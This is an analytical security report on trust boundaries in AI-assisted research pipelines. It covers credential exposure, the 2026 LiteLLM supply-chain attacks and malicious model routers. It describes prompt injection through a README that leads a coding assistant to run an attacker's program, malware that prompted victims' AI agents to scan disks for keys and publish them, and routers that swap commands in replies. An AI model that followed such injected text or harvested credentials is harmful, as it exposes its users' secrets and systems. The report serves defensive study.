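# Trust boundaries in AI-assisted research pipelines: what a compromised local machine, provider or cloud host exposes

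## The example pipeline, its assets and how a trust boundary is drawn

An AI-assisted research pipeline is a chain of programs and online services in which a language model does part of the work of a study, such as writing code, reading the output and drafting the analysis. The pipeline includes an agent, a program that repeatedly sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the reply (opening a file, running a command) and sends back the result. Most researchers rent the model, the database and often the computer that runs the code, usually from different companies. Each company can read or change some part of the work, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems.

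Such pipelines already run real studies. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that designed and analysed three psychology studies, using data from 288 recruited participants. The company that built the agents employs several of the paper's authors. The agents called models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Google through each provider's API, the interface that a company offers to other people's programs. They also wrote the code that set up the study on Prolific, a recruitment site. A person pressed the launch button, although one more API call would have launched the study. A project took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, plus roughly $4,500 in payments to participants.

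Fox and Fox (2026), in *Experiments in Agentic AI for Science*, built a cataloguing agent that is closer to what one academic could put together in a few weeks. It is a Python program that runs on a workstation or in Google Colab, which runs notebooks (documents containing executable code) on Google's machines. The agent calls Google's Gemini models and keeps its shared table in Google Sheets. Wehr and colleagues spread their prompts over five companies, so each sees only a part, whereas Google holds the code, prompts and data in the Colab version of Fox and Fox's agent. Which arrangement is safer depends on what one wants to protect and from whom.

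### One experiment, from laptop to notebook

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model makes the same reasoning errors as people. She has written 200 puzzles and collected answers from 300 participants. She keeps the solutions private, because solutions posted on the web may end up in a model's training data.

Her pipeline has five components. A coding agent runs on her laptop and sends model requests to a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several providers. The provider that answers is the model host, the company whose servers run the model. A Postgres database, which another company hosts for her, stores the puzzles, solutions, responses and scores. A Colab notebook does the heavy computing because the laptop has no suitable graphics processor.

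The work starts when she asks the agent for a script that scores the responses. At this point the laptop holds all the material in readable form: the project folder, the draft paper, the agent's record of past conversations, and a settings file with two credentials. A credential is a key, password or access token that lets its holder act on an account. These two give access to her router account and her database. Her browser holds a third because she is logged in to Google.

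The agent builds a prompt from her request, its standing instructions and the files it has opened, and sends it to the router. The router now holds the prompt, her key for the router and its own keys for the providers. It forwards the prompt to the model host, which runs the model and sends the reply back through the router, so both companies hold the reply too.

The reply contains a command to print the first twenty rows of the response table, and the agent runs it on the laptop with the database key. The database company's server has the rows in readable form while it answers, even if its disks are encrypted. The agent then adds the rows to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents this loop as an algorithm in which every reply and tool result is added to one list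 of messages, and the full list is sent to the model with each new call. The paper covers OpenClaw and similar open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine, but coding agents share the basic loop. The router and the model host therefore receive twenty people's answers, though the researcher never typed them into a prompt.

The notebook's code then fetches the responses, trains the small model on part of them, and writes the scores to the database. This requires a database key, so the runtime, the remote machine where the code runs, holds the key as well as the participants' data and the new model weights. Google operates that machine. Finally, the agent reads the scores and drafts a results paragraph, which again passes through the router and the model host.

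All of these connections are encrypted in transit, but the encryption hides none of this from the companies at either end. The usual protocol, TLS (the one behind the padlock in a browser), sets up secret keys between two endpoints and encrypts what passes between them, so a stranger on a café's wireless network can't read it. The laptop's encrypted connection ends at the router, which has to read the request to identify the model and may have to rewrite it in the chosen provider's format. The router then opens a second encrypted connection to the model host. An ordinary server cannot run the model on encrypted text. It needs the words or the numbers that stand for them, which anyone with the model's vocabulary list can turn back into words. If the prompt were encrypted so that the router couldn't read it, the router couldn't translate it, and the model host would still have to decrypt it.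 Some hardware can shield a running program from the machine's operator, but an ordinary API call gives no assurance that the host uses it.

### What there is to protect

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists four kinds of asset: sensitive data, credentials, the underlying machines (including the bill for them), and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. A research pipeline has a few more that an office assistant would not have. Security writers sort the possible harms into losses of confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) and availability.

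| Asset | Where it sits in the example | What matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Settings file, browser, notebook | Secrecy | A copied key works as well as the original until someone revokes it |
| Unpublished ideas | Draft paper, nearly every prompt | Secrecy, until publication | A competitor who reads the prompt needs little else |
| Participant data | Database, notebook, some prompts | Secrecy | She promised it, and nobody can undo a leak |
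| Test answers | Database | Secrecy | A model trained on the solutions scores well without reasoning |
| Model weights | Runtime, her Google storage | Correctness here; secrecy for an unreleased or dangerous model | Altered weights spoil the comparison with people |
| Correct results | Database, draft paper | Correctness | A wrong score looks exactly like a right one |
| Budget | Router account, cloud accounts | Availability | A thief who spends the credit stops the work |

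A few of these entries are judgement calls. Participant data has to be accurate as well as private, and quietly changing a solution harms the scores as much as changing a response. The ranking is still useful because the remedies differ so much. A backup can restore availability, and correctness if someone notices the change in time, but not secrecy.

### Trust boundary and trusted computing base

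A trust boundary separates the components a design relies on to behave correctly from those it must check or limit. The researcher draws one whether or not she thinks about it. When she gives the notebook a database key with full rights, she puts Google's machine on the trusted side.

The trusted computing base consists of the components on that side, whose compromise defeats the design's protections. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives the classic account, describing it as a small amount of hardware and software on which security depends, set apart from a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". The paper's example is a digitally signed message. Anyone can fetch it from a server they distrust, because checking the signature shows whether the signer sent it, so neither the server nor the connection belongs to the trusted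 computing base. The paper adds that if an outside component fails, the system may refuse access that it should have granted, but it must never grant access that it should have refused.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. This definition works well for a single computer but poorly for a chain of rented services, because a router can read every prompt without enforcing any policy of the researcher's. Dehghantanha instead defines the TCB as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security, which includes the router.

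Whether a component belongs to the trusted computing base also depends on the asset. Suppose the researcher signs each file of scores with a key that stays on her laptop, and checks the signature before she uses the file. The database company can still delete the scores or return an older signed version, but it cannot forge new ones without her noticing. The database is therefore outside the trusted computing base for the correctness of newly written scores, but it remains inside for the secrecy of participant data, because signing a file does not hide its contents.

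### Malicious, breached, compelled or mistaken

A company outside the trust boundary can fail its customer in several ways, and the safeguards against one often do nothing about another. Contracts and privacy policies give little protection against a malicious operator, who intends to read or alter the work. Withholding the text or checking what comes back does help.

A breached operator is honest, but an intruder has broken into its systems. The intruder gets whatever the operator has stored when the break-in starts, plus whatever passes through while it lasts. Zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after answering, reduces the stored data but doesn't protect live traffic.

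An honest operator may also be under a legal order to hand over data it holds or keep data it would otherwise have deleted. This mainly threatens secrecy, because complying can expose the data but doesn't change the scores. Honest operators can make mistakes too, such as leaving a log file on a public server or sending one customer's reply to another. Mistakes can affect secrecy, correctness or availability, and the researcher can also make them.

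Dehghantanha lists five classes of adversary, including compromised services and insiders, and covers insiders' errors as well as their misuse. The list does not include courts. That may be reasonable for a company's helpdesk agent, but a researcher who interviews dissidents or undocumented migrants would want to add them.

### The exposed set

A component's exposed set is everything that compromising it gives away. This includes whatever the component holds in readable form and whatever its readable credentials open, including any further credentials found that way and what they open in turn.

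In symbols, let H(c) be what component c holds in readable form, and O(k) what credential k opens. The exposed set E(c) is the smallest set S such that

- S contains H(c), and
- whenever S contains a credential k, S also contains O(k).

We compute the set by starting with H(c) and adding everything its credentials open. If this adds new credentials, we add what those open too, and repeat until there is nothing new to add. The definition must specify the smallest set because the set of everything in the pipeline also meets both conditions. The smallest set excludes anything that no chain of credentials reaches.

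This is an application of attack graphs, which security researchers have used for decades to map how a break-in spreads. The closest precedent is *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009). The nodes in its graphs are machines, user accounts and groups of accounts, and an arrow between two nodes means that whoever controls the first can control the second. For example, if Alice has logged in to her desktop computer, an intruder there can act as Alice. If her project group administers a test machine, the intruder can control that machine too. Removing Alice from the group removes this path. In an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, Dunagan and colleagues found a modest number of such changes that reduced by 96% the number of machines from which a large-scale attack of this type could start. Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, calls the same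 pattern credential chaining and models it as a contagion on a real Windows network. In credential chaining, an intruder steals credentials on one system, uses them to log in to another, and repeats the process there.

The repeat-until-nothing-changes procedure has a precedent in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006). The paper represents a network's configuration as facts and known attack techniques as rules, and a program applies the rules repeatedly to derive what an attacker could gain. It also discusses monotonicity, an assumption earlier researchers had introduced, which is that an attacker never has to give up one privilege to gain another. The exposed set relies on the same assumption. Because the set only grows and a pipeline contains finitely many things, the procedure always ends, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result.

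The method overstates the damage when a key has expired or the account also requires a code from a phone, and understates it when a party can write as well as read. Ou and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a file server, replaces a program stored there and waits for somebody at a workstation to run it. The attacker needs no credential for the workstation. A router or model host that alters a reply is in much the same position, because the agent on the laptop acts on the reply. The exposed set therefore covers what a party gets by reading and by using keys, and tampering needs a separate assessment.

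#### The laptop

An intruder on the researcher's laptop finds the project folder, the draft, the past conversations, the router key, the database key and the logged-in Google session. With the router key, the intruder can spend her budget. With the database key, they can read the puzzles, solutions, responses and scores, and also change them if the key allows it. The Google session gives access to the stored weights and the notebook, which contains an access token for a private model repository. The intruder can use that token to reach the weights of her previous project, but nothing in the repository gives them any further access.

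By then every asset in the table has been compromised. The router's own keys at the providers and a backup disk in a drawer remain outside the compromised set. So do the participants' names, provided that the recruitment site never passed them on and no login on the laptop gives access to them.

The agent makes this worse mostly by giving an intruder one more way in. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw and observed that such agents run with the full privileges of the user who starts them. Each stage inside the agent has those privileges, so nothing in the agent limits the damage from a fault in one stage. Coding agents often run under tighter limits, and Pirch and colleagues exclude them from their study for that reason. But limits on the agent do not restrict a malicious program running beside it under the same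 user account. Many designs for safer agents do not cover this case. Pirch and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker has no direct access to the host or its files.

#### The model host

Now suppose the laptop is sound but someone has compromised the model host, and the researcher lets the agent work only with invented sample rows. The host holds her prompts and the replies, which contain her idea, her scoring script and much of her draft. It also holds what it needs to recognise the router as a customer, but that opens only an account at the host itself. There is no other credential to follow, so the procedure stops at the host. She has lost one of the seven assets, the unpublished idea, though for some projects that is the most important one.

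One afternoon the script fails to connect to the database, so she pastes the connection string, which contains the database's address and password, into the chat and asks what is wrong with it. The starting set now contains a credential. In the first round, that credential gives access to the participants' responses, the solutions and the scores. The exposed set now holds five of the seven assets, all except the weights and the budget. The router's exposed set has grown in the same way, because the string passed through the router first.

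Deleting the chat from the laptop does not help, since the copies that matter are elsewhere. The agent also sends the password again with every call as long as the conversation continues. Revoking the password helps because it removes an arrow from the graph, in the terms of Dunagan and colleagues, although rows that someone has already copied stay copied. If the password had only allowed reading the table of puzzles, pasting it would have added only the puzzles to the exposed set.

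### Prompt injection and the untrusted model

Unlike the attacks described so far, prompt injection does not require an attacker to control any of the five components. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant picks a project and reads its README, the file that explains how to install it. An attacker has added an instruction there for the AI to download and run a certain program. The instruction enters the model's context, the model's next reply contains the command, and the assistant executes it. In the researcher's pipeline, such an instruction could come from a survey participant. Her survey has a free-text box and the agent reads the responses, so whatever a participant types there ends up in the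 same prompt as her instructions.

The weakness lies in how language models take in text. A properly written database program receives commands and data through separate channels, but a language model receives both in one sequence of text, and nothing in it reliably marks which instructions the model should follow. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, attributes the weakness to this missing separation between data and code. All four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues examined feed trusted and untrusted material into one shared context. Developers can add a standing instruction to ignore commands in documents, but that instruction is part of the same sequence, and later text can override it.

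Recent threat models therefore place the language model outside the trust boundary. nccdavid argued early for treating language models as potential threat actors, which in practice means denying a model any asset that one would not give an attacker. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as "completely untrusted". They compare it to a user of a shared computer who may fall for a phishing email, while a well-built operating system still protects everyone else's files. They doubt that anyone will make models resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future, so the software around the model has to enforce the rules. Distrusting the model is separate from distrusting its host, because an honest and secure company's model can still follow the line in the README.

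Dehghantanha's survey calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything runs, but it also lists the model's weights and system prompt (its standing instructions) inside the trusted computing base. Under the 1992 definition, a component cannot be both untrusted and part of that base. If the checks work whatever the model produces, bad output does no harm and the weights belong outside the base.

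Perhaps the answer again depends on the asset. A tool that never gives the model access to the database password protects the password however badly the model behaves. No comparable check exists for a scoring script that runs without errors but drops the wrong forty participants. Unless the researcher recomputes the scores another way, she is relying on the model for correct results, however she classifies it in her threat model.

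## A compromised local machine: the LiteLLM releases of 2026

The laptop has the largest exposed set in the example pipeline. A supply-chain attack can compromise it without a break-in, by hiding malicious code in software the owner installs on purpose. In 2026, attackers twice put malware that collected keys into LiteLLM, a free package that many AI programs depend on.

### Why keys collect around LiteLLM

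Model providers expect requests in different formats. LiteLLM translates between them, so a programmer can write every request in OpenAI's format and send it to any of more than 100 models, according to *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) by Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google. A researcher can use LiteLLM as a library in a script. A lab can also run it as a proxy server, which serves as the lab's own router. Members send their requests to the proxy, which adds the right provider's key and forwards them.

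Both uses give LiteLLM access to keys. A script that compares models from five providers needs five keys, usually stored in a settings file or in environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The proxy server keeps its keys in a database. In April 2026 attackers exploited a flaw that let them read that database without logging in, within 36 hours of the flaw's disclosure. Commenting on the attack for SC Media, the security specialist Krell said that LiteLLM "sits in a position of concentrated trust" and that its users should assess it as they would a password store. Incident reports from LiteLLM (2026), the company behind the package, also describe a fault from March that could copy keys from request headers into spending logs as plain text.

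Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it has data on. Socket, another security company, puts weekly downloads at about 23 million, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. Many people have LiteLLM only because it came with another tool.

### From a leaked key to a malicious release

The October attack started with a mistake on 27 May 2026, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, a system for running AI agents. According to the company's root-cause report, quoted in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the team soon noticed the error, overwrote the file's public version and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

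On 10 October an unidentified attacker used it to enter the platform. LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and nobody had restricted it to that task, so it gave the owner's full rights to every repository. That evening the attacker added workflows (scripts that GitHub's machines run automatically) to two repositories. The workflows sent out the GitHub tokens of two more engineers, and the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, still found traces of the runs.

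The release itself took a few hours on 21 October:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protection on the code and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, owned by "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI" |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI, the public index of Python packages |
| 11:46 | Docker images, ready-made bundles of the software, follow |
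| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | The affected labels on Docker Hub no longer lead to the malicious image |

A release normally needed approval from a special account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week the team had relaxed this rule to ship fixes more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid.

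This account replaces the one LiteLLM gave on the day of the attack, when it believed that the tokens came from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet, and suspected a recently patched flaw. Two days later, the company said that some of its early assumptions had been wrong or incomplete, and named the root-cause report as the authoritative record. In its first account, LiteLLM also said it had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, put a user's GitHub token in the body of a response in certain situations. Whether or not this played a part in the attack, it means that a proxy that logs whole responses may be storing its users' credentials without anyone intending it.

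The attack also illustrates an exposed set. The master key gave access to the platform, which held the owner's token. That token gave access to the repositories, where workflows exposed two more tokens. Each of these steps used a credential from the one before. The spread from the release pipeline to users' machines required no password from users, because they had already agreed to run LiteLLM's code.

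The number of people this reached is uncertain. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads in the roughly two hours the package was on PyPI. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of infected machines may be much lower. However, the figure excludes the Docker images. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

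About four and a half hours after the upload, by Martin's count, the attacker was testing stolen credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to see which AI models each account could use. Help Net Security counts the four and a half hours from the theft instead, which would put the tests somewhat later. In a few accounts, the attacker then listed users, roles and further access keys.

### What the malware looked for

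ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports an analysis by the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, which found that the malicious version contained three files absent from LiteLLM's public source code. Whenever Python starts, it executes any line beginning with "import" in the ".pth" files in its package folder. It also loads a file called "sitecustomize.py" if there is one. The attacker used the ".pth" file to start a program that collected credentials, and "sitecustomize.py" to start a background process that could fetch more code.

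The malware therefore ran even when no program loaded LiteLLM (Endor Labs, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*; Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). Running a statistics script in the same Python environment was enough to trigger it.

The collecting program was about 1,200 lines long and had 16 modules. Between them, ITmedia and Help Net Security list these targets:

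- credentials for AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Kubernetes and Docker
- SSH keys, which log in to other machines, and GPG keys, which sign and decrypt files
- private TLS keys, Git credentials and tokens for package registries
- passwords and cookies saved in the browser, and the browsing history
- environment variables and the history of typed commands
- the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor
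- provider keys and model settings in the database of a LiteLLM proxy

The login files are a fairly new target for theft. A coding agent saves one so that its user doesn't have to log in every time. An attacker who copies the file may be able to run the agent on the victim's subscription and, depending on the product, open conversations stored under the account. Socket's researchers caution that the code targeting the proxy database shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't prove that it worked against any particular server.

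The program encrypted what it found and sent it to an address disguised as a routine health check, on a domain that imitated the project's name. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) analysed the release on the day of the attack. According to Help Net Security, it found seven builds covering macOS, Linux and Windows, so laptops were targets as well as servers.

The background process matters more for working out what was lost. Every hour, it checked a file on GitHub for a server address from which it could download and run more Python code. The file was empty when Socket's researchers looked on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later. On a machine where the process was still running, the attacker could use anything the user's account could reach, so the list above is a minimum.

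Checking for the infection could also trigger it, because the obvious command for finding the installed version of LiteLLM, "pip show litellm", runs Python. A coding agent asked to "check whether we're affected" would quite likely run pip. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports the company's advice to delete the malicious files from the command line first, then stop the background process and ideally rebuild the whole environment.

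### The March release and the stolen archive

The March compromise of LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. A criminal group called TeamPCP had published a malicious version of Trivy, which LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. The malicious scanner could read the project's token for publishing on PyPI, and on 24 March the group used that token to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. PyPI's incident report (PyPI, 2026) also traces the release to a token exposed through Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the two versions stayed up for about 40 minutes.

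This malware also searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and command histories. Willison (2026) reproduces a long list of the files it read, including ".pgpass", which stores passwords for Postgres databases like the one in the example. Snyk notes that the package passed pip's integrity check. The check compares files with the package's own list of fingerprints, and the attacker had published both with genuine credentials.

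One of the victims worked at FutureSearch. By the company's account, LiteLLM 1.82.8 went up at 10:52 that morning. At 10:58 Cursor, an AI code editor, started a tool for its agent on a developer's laptop, using a command that downloads a program and runs it in one step. The tool depended on LiteLLM, so the command fetched the new version even though nobody had decided to install or update LiteLLM that day.

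By 11:09 the laptop had frozen under about 11,000 processes and the developer forced a restart, which interrupted the malware while it was writing the file meant to keep it on the machine. FutureSearch first suspected a runaway loop in Claude Code and didn't find the malicious package until 11:40. The processes probably multiplied because the malware started new copies of Python, each of which started the malware again. The October version set a marker to prevent this, so it would not have alerted a victim by freezing the machine.

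The scale of the March theft became clearer in August. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files from the attack. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock traced 118,829 sets of data, all from machines that build and test software automatically, to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, working from a separate dataset, reported close to 2,500 exposed organisations but stressed that exposure does not confirm a breach. Some of the keys may have expired or given very little access.

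Many files in the archive have no obvious owner, because they contain passwords and keys but no company address or server name. A lone academic's files would probably look like that, so she can't count on a warning from whoever finds the archive, and any warning may come five months late. Assured (2026) reports that Wiz saw people test and use secrets from the March theft, and that in some cases they began exploring the victims' AWS accounts within 24 hours.

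### Other routes, and the trade in model access

Many packages besides LiteLLM could have delivered this malware. In May 2026 a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript package index, and two on PyPI, including Mistral's official client library. The malicious code in Mistral's library ran only when a program loaded the library. A malicious editor plug-in, or an infostealer (a program written to copy saved logins) hidden in another download, would have access to the same files if it ran under the same user account.

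In August 2025, attackers used victims' own AI agents to search their machines. They published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, with a script that looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*, the script prompted the agent to scan the disk for tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted the results in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. In a second wave, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public and copy them to other accounts. For a researcher, that would make her unpublished code and drafts public, with copies she could not delete.

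Thieves want model access because they can turn it into money quickly. Wiz connects the AWS tests in October with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on stolen cloud accounts and leave the victims with the bill. Thieves can also easily resell access by setting up a proxy in front of the stolen account and charging customers to use it. The buyers never see the key, so they can't resell it. Their requests arrive under the victim's name, so the provider may suspend the victim if a buyer breaks its rules. Buyers also take a risk by sending their prompts through a router run by a criminal.

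### The exposed set in the example pipeline

Suppose the researcher asks her agent at noon UTC on 21 October to install a tool for comparing language models. The tool depends on LiteLLM and accepts any recent version, so the installer picks 1.107.0. The malware starts when the agent next runs a Python command.

Her agent loads the router and database keys from the settings file into environment variables, where the collecting program finds them. The program also takes the agent's login file and the Google cookies from her browser. If she has followed the suggestion to sign her score files, it takes the signing key too.

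The stolen router key, database key and cookies give the attacker the same access that the intruder on her laptop had in the earlier example, including access to the weights of her previous project. But Google may reject a cookie used on an unfamiliar device, and a strong passphrase would protect the copied signing key, at least until she typed it on the infected laptop.

The earlier conclusion that the database can sit outside the trusted computing base for the correctness of new scores holds only while the laptop is uncompromised. It relied on a forged file failing the signature check. An attacker who has both the signing key and a database key with write access can replace the scores and sign the new file, which will then pass her check.

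The program collected credentials and histories but not ordinary documents, so it did not steal the draft paper. But the notebook and the puzzles would still reveal most of the idea, and the background process could fetch code to copy the whole project folder.

She could have avoided this by waiting to install the new release. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions within two hours in both attacks, so an installer set to skip releases less than a day old would not have installed them. GMO Flatt Security, which offers a service that holds new packages back for three days, claims that none of its users suffered harm in October. A delay works only if somebody else installs the package first and notices the attack, and it delays urgent security fixes too.

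### What still helps once the laptop is lost

LiteLLM advised everyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on a connected computer to change every password and access key the computer could reach. That includes the repository token inside the notebook, even though the token was never on the laptop. She has to make these changes from another device, because a new key typed on the infected machine would be exposed just as the old one was. She should also end all open sessions, because on some services a stolen cookie keeps working after a password change.

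Revoking a stolen credential is the only remedy that makes the copy useless. If the attacker began testing AWS keys four and a half hours after the upload, nearly three hours after PyPI had pulled the package, a victim who heard the news at once and knew which keys to revoke could have revoked them first. But in May, LiteLLM's own team had the right list and still missed one key on it, which continued to work in October. A researcher would do well to list her credentials before she needs to revoke them, and to keep the list somewhere other than her laptop.

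A spending cap limits the loss of budget even if nobody notices the theft. If the router refuses requests after $50 a month, a thief with the key can cost her at most what is left of the $50. This only works if the router's servers enforce the cap and nothing on the laptop can lift it. If her browser is logged in to the router's account page, the stolen cookies may let the thief raise the limit. Some cloud services' "budgets" only send a warning email and don't stop the spending. A cap also doesn't protect secrecy, since reading the entire response table costs almost nothing.

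#### A token that lasts one hour

Suppose the database company replaces her permanent key with tokens that expire after 60 minutes. The laptop receives one at 12:00 and the malware copies it at 12:10. If an attacker first tries it at around 16:10, as in October, the token will have expired more than three hours earlier, whereas a permanent key would still work.

This apparent success depends on the attacker being slow. The token was valid for another 50 minutes, and copying 300 people's answers takes seconds. The October malware already checked stolen AWS credentials automatically, so making it download the data too would have taken little extra work. A short token lifetime protects the budget better than it protects participant data, because the budget takes time to spend.

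The laptop usually gets each new token by using a saved login or a longer-lived "refresh" token stored in a file. If the malware copies that credential too, the attacker can keep requesting new tokens from anywhere until she revokes it, despite each token's 60-minute lifetime.

Suppose the laptop proves its identity with a key locked inside a chip, so there is no key file to copy. The attacker can no longer renew tokens from another machine, but malware on the laptop can request a new one whenever the old one expires, just as the agent does. Let T be the token's lifetime and D the time from infection until she removes the malware or cuts off renewal. An attacker who copies one token and leaves has access for at most T, while one whose malware stays on the laptop has access for up to D + T. If tokens last an hour and she cleans the laptop five days after infection, when she reads about the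 attack, the attacker has had up to 121 hours of access. Cutting the token lifetime to five minutes would reduce that by 55 minutes.

After the March attack, which used a stolen publishing token, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing. Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that releases no longer relied on any long-lived publishing credential. This closed the route used in March, but in October the attacker instead took over the pipeline that could request a publishing credential. The change made the attack harder, since it now required three engineers' tokens and an altered pipeline. However, the GitHub tokens that gave access to the pipeline still worked 11 days after the first thefts.

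#### Hardware keys, second devices and distant logs

A hardware-held key sits in a chip or small USB device that signs requests without releasing the key. Malware can't send the key to the attacker, but it can use the device to sign things while the device is connected. Some devices require a touch for each signature, which limits malware to one signature per touch. The researcher still can't see what she is signing, so malware could swap the file just before she touches the device to sign her scores. Most model providers issue API keys as plain strings that a program must be able to read. The alternative for those keys is to keep them off the laptop, in a vault that makes the calls for the agent.

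Approval on a second device avoids the problem of the unseen file if it shows her what she is approving. Her phone could display "export all 300 responses" or "raise the limit to $5,000" and wait for her answer. The text has to come from the database company or the router, because a compromised laptop could falsify any message composed on it. This approach suits rare, drastic actions, because if she had to approve every query, she would soon do so without reading.

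While releases had to be approved with the device in LiteLLM's office, a thief with copied tokens could not approve one. Once any two engineers could approve a release instead, two engineers' tokens were enough, and the attacker had both. Keeping the device requirement might only have delayed the attacker, because a token with the owner's rights can change many of a project's rules. It would at least have forced the attacker to make another visible change.

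Logs kept off the laptop can't prevent a theft, but the researcher may be able to use them to find out what was taken. LiteLLM's investigators had less evidence because the attacker had deleted the workflow records, and the company's first explanation turned out to be wrong. The malware could likewise delete or edit anything recorded on the researcher's laptop, but it couldn't erase the database company's query log unless her key allowed it. If that log shows a full download of the response table at four in the afternoon from an address she doesn't recognise, she has to tell 300 participants. If it shows only her own queries, she may be able to reassure them, but a query that the malware sent through her laptop would carry her address and key, and only the time or wording might distinguish it from hers.

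## A router between the agent and the model: the study of 428 routers

Unlike the LiteLLM malware, a dishonest router doesn't need to get onto the laptop to steal data, because the agent sends it every prompt and acts on whatever comes back. OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, reports more than 10 million users and over 300 trillion tokens a month, according to *VeriRouter* (2026), a proposal for checking routers' work. Tokens here are the word fragments that models read and write, not access tokens.

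### Two encrypted connections with plain text between them

The researcher chooses a router by entering its address in her agent's settings. Her encrypted connection ends at the router, and a second one runs from there to the model host. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a router a "machine-in-the-middle by design". The router decrypts the host's reply, records the usage for billing, encrypts the reply again and sends it to the agent.

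TLS detects changes made between the two ends of a connection. A router receives the model's reply over one connection and sends it to the agent over another. If the router edits the reply in between, the agent's TLS check still succeeds.

A request may pass through several routers in a row. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of malicious routers, gives the example of a developer who buys model access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace (as recounted in a blog post on the paper, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, 2026). The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes the request to the model host. All four can read the request, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others.

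Nothing in the reply lets the agent check that it came from the model. Sending the same question directly to the host and comparing the answers wouldn't show this either, because models usually choose their words partly at random, so two untampered answers can differ. *VeriRouter* points out that a client who receives a bad answer therefore can't tell whether the router interfered or the model made a mistake.

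### When the reply is a command

If a router falsifies an answer in a chat, it harms the user only if she believes the answer and acts on it. But a model's reply to an agent can contain a command, and if the router alters that command, the agent may run it immediately with the researcher's privileges.

Suppose the model replies with a command to install "requests", a common Python library. The router changes the name to "reqeusts", which an attacker has registered on the same package index. The agent installs the wrong package, and the attack can then proceed as it did with LiteLLM. Unlike prompt injection, this attack works without fooling the model, so even a model that perfectly resists manipulation gives no protection against it.

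A router that only reads traffic gets the researcher's prompts, her idea and any password the agent sends. By altering one command, it can also get everything a compromised laptop exposes, which in her case includes all seven assets.

Liu and colleagues showed that altered commands almost always reached four agent programs in a valid form, but they did not measure how often the agents ran them. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this. They put their own router between four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) and the models, and had it insert 400 prepared malicious actions into three real programming tasks. In their most permissive modes, the agents blocked none of the malicious actions.

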